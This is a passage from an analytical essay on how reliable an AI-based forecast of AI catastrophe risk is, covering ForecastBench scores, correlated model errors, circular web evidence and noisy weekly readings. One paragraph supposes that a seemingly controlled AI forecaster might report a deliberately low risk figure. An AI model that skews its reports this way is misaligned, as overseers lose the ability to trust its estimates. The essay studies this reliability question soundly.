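The institute trusts AI forecasts mainly because of ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting ability. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have learned the answers in training. Some questions are generated automatically from databases, such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

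Epoch AI describes the score as a Brier Index, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, on which 100 is perfect and an uninformed guess gets 50. Leaving aside the adjustment, this corresponds to 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these results:

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
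| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

The Forecasting Research Institute announced the tie in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on the database questions in May.

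The tie is less certain than it looks from the scores. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. The test therefore found no evidence of a difference, but this doesn't establish that the two are equally accurate. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the current ones. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

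AI systems have clearly become good at forecasting the next few months, and a separate contest supports this. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On yes-or-no questions, this means the bots gave what happened a probability about 0.3% lower than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had lost by 20 points, which means a probability about 18% lower.

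A more important objection is that Cassi's system achieved the tie, not the Outlook's four models. Those four are general-purpose models with a search tool, and models without special tuning still score below ordinary people. This objection may not hold for long, since Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

The objection about rare events is more serious, because errors of the size that matter barely change ForecastBench's score. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.047%, and a forecaster gives it the Outlook's 0.47%. This tenfold error raises the expected Brier score by (0.0047 − 0.00047)², or about 0.00002. The gap between the scores of superforecasters and untuned models is roughly 3,000 times as large. A system could therefore match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still be wrong by a factor of ten about catastrophes.

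In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI's advantage in forecasting lies mainly in speed, which lets AI systems ground almost every part of a forecast in past frequencies and detailed analysis. De Neufville works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. But however much a system reads, it won't find a past frequency for AI catastrophes. He also says that AI systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes apply probability incorrectly, which could explain some oddities in the Outlook's path over time.

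The institute also cannot easily test the Outlook on the past, for instance by asking what value it would have shown in 2020. Later information may leak into the test through the model's training data or through search results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) discuss many such leaks in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, and warn that good test results may not carry over to real-world forecasting. ForecastBench avoids the leaks by asking about the future, but good results on it may still not carry over.

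Doing as well as superforecasters is also least reassuring on questions about AI, because an AI system could match their general record and still share the blind spot about AI progress that Todd found in them.

### Shared opinions and circular evidence

Averaging four models' forecasts reduces error less if the models make the same mistakes. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of ρ, averaging the four is as good as averaging 4/(1 + 3ρ) independent forecasters. That is 1.6 forecasters at a correlation of 0.5 and about 1.2 at 0.8. The formula is exact for a mean and a reasonable approximation for a median. The institute could estimate ρ from the models' errors on ForecastBench, although the correlation may be higher on questions where the only evidence is other people's opinions.

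The best evidence that AI models share opinions comes from Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The question had no deadline, and the models couldn't search the web. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%.

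The models' agreement is probably not evidence of information the researchers lack. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks their answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the companies' training, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. The Outlook's four models come from just two companies, though their answers about 2050 differed by a factor of five.

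Adding more models wouldn't necessarily help. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, while a team of the ten best bots lost by only 0.26. The organisers chose those ten for their forecasting record. The Outlook chooses its models for general capability, which is related to forecasting skill but isn't the same. Picking the best forecasters from as many companies as possible would be better.

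Web searches make the evidence more circular. A model that looks for estimates of AI risk will find the expert panel's figures, so a similar figure from the model doesn't confirm them. It will also find mistakes. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's launch announcement misreports Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

The models could even find the Outlook's own earlier readings. Suppose they give 70% weight to last week's published figure and 30% to their own analysis, and both start at 6%. If new evidence raises their own analysis to 10%, the reading would be 7.2% after one week, 8.0% after two and only 9.0% after four. Readers might take this gradual rise to mean that the danger was growing every week. Running the same questions with published estimates blocked would show how much the models rely on them.

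The most troubling circularity is that AI systems are judging the danger from AI. In Kauk's study, 88% of the models' answers named loss of control as the most likely cause of disaster. The definition given to the models included AI systems that only appear to be under control. If such a system were among the Outlook's forecasters, it might have a reason to give a low figure, and the gauge would be least reliable when the danger was greatest. There is no sign that this has happened, and Opus 5's low estimate could just as well be the most accurate. Continuing to compare the AI forecasts with human ones would provide some protection, because it would at least reveal an unexplained gap.

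### Readings that move without news

A weekly gauge also picks up noise. When Kauk put the same question to each model several times, only 54% of the variation between single answers reflected stable differences between models and their settings. The rest came from models giving different answers when asked again. Averaging five answers raised the stable share to 85%, so asking each model several times a week and averaging its answers would be an easy way to reduce the noise.

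The weekly readings allow a test for excessive movement that doesn't require a catastrophe. If a probability already reflects all the available evidence, nobody can predict its next change, and the squared changes up to the deadline should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the first reading. For the 6% by 2050, that is 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.056. If the reading typically moved by two percentage points a week, each week would add 0.0004, and the sum would reach that average after 141 weeks, more than 20 years before the deadline. The sum can exceed the average by chance, but such large weekly swings would be a strong sign of noise.

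Replacing one of the models can cause larger jumps, even without any news about AI risk. Suppose the middle two forecasts for 2050 were 5.5% and 6.5%, giving a median of 6%. Replacing Opus 5 with a new model that forecasts 8% would raise the median to 7%, while instead replacing GPT-6 Astra with one that forecasts 2% would lower it to 3.75%.

The rule for choosing models makes such changes frequent. According to Mantell and Stewart, by 23 October Opus 5.5 was tied with GPT-6 Astra for first place on the ECI, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had caught up with Fable 5.1. If they were all eligible, two of the four original models would have dropped out within six weeks of the launch. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named those two newer models as the leaders, which would have pushed out the other two original models.

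More capable models may also give higher estimates. In Kauk's study, a typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest, and more expensive models tend to be more capable. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones once Kauk allowed for price and other differences, so a steady upward drift is far from certain. But this possibility complicates the test of the 1.42 factor, because a jump in the top ECI score would also bring new forecasters into the ensemble.

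The institute could separate the two effects by keeping the original four models running alongside their replacements, with access to the same news. Suppose the original models' estimate rises from 6% to 6.3% by December, while the replacements' estimate is 8%. The news would then account for 0.3 points of the rise and the change of models for the other 1.7. This would work best over short periods, because companies retire old models, and a model from 2026 may misjudge news about much more advanced AI.
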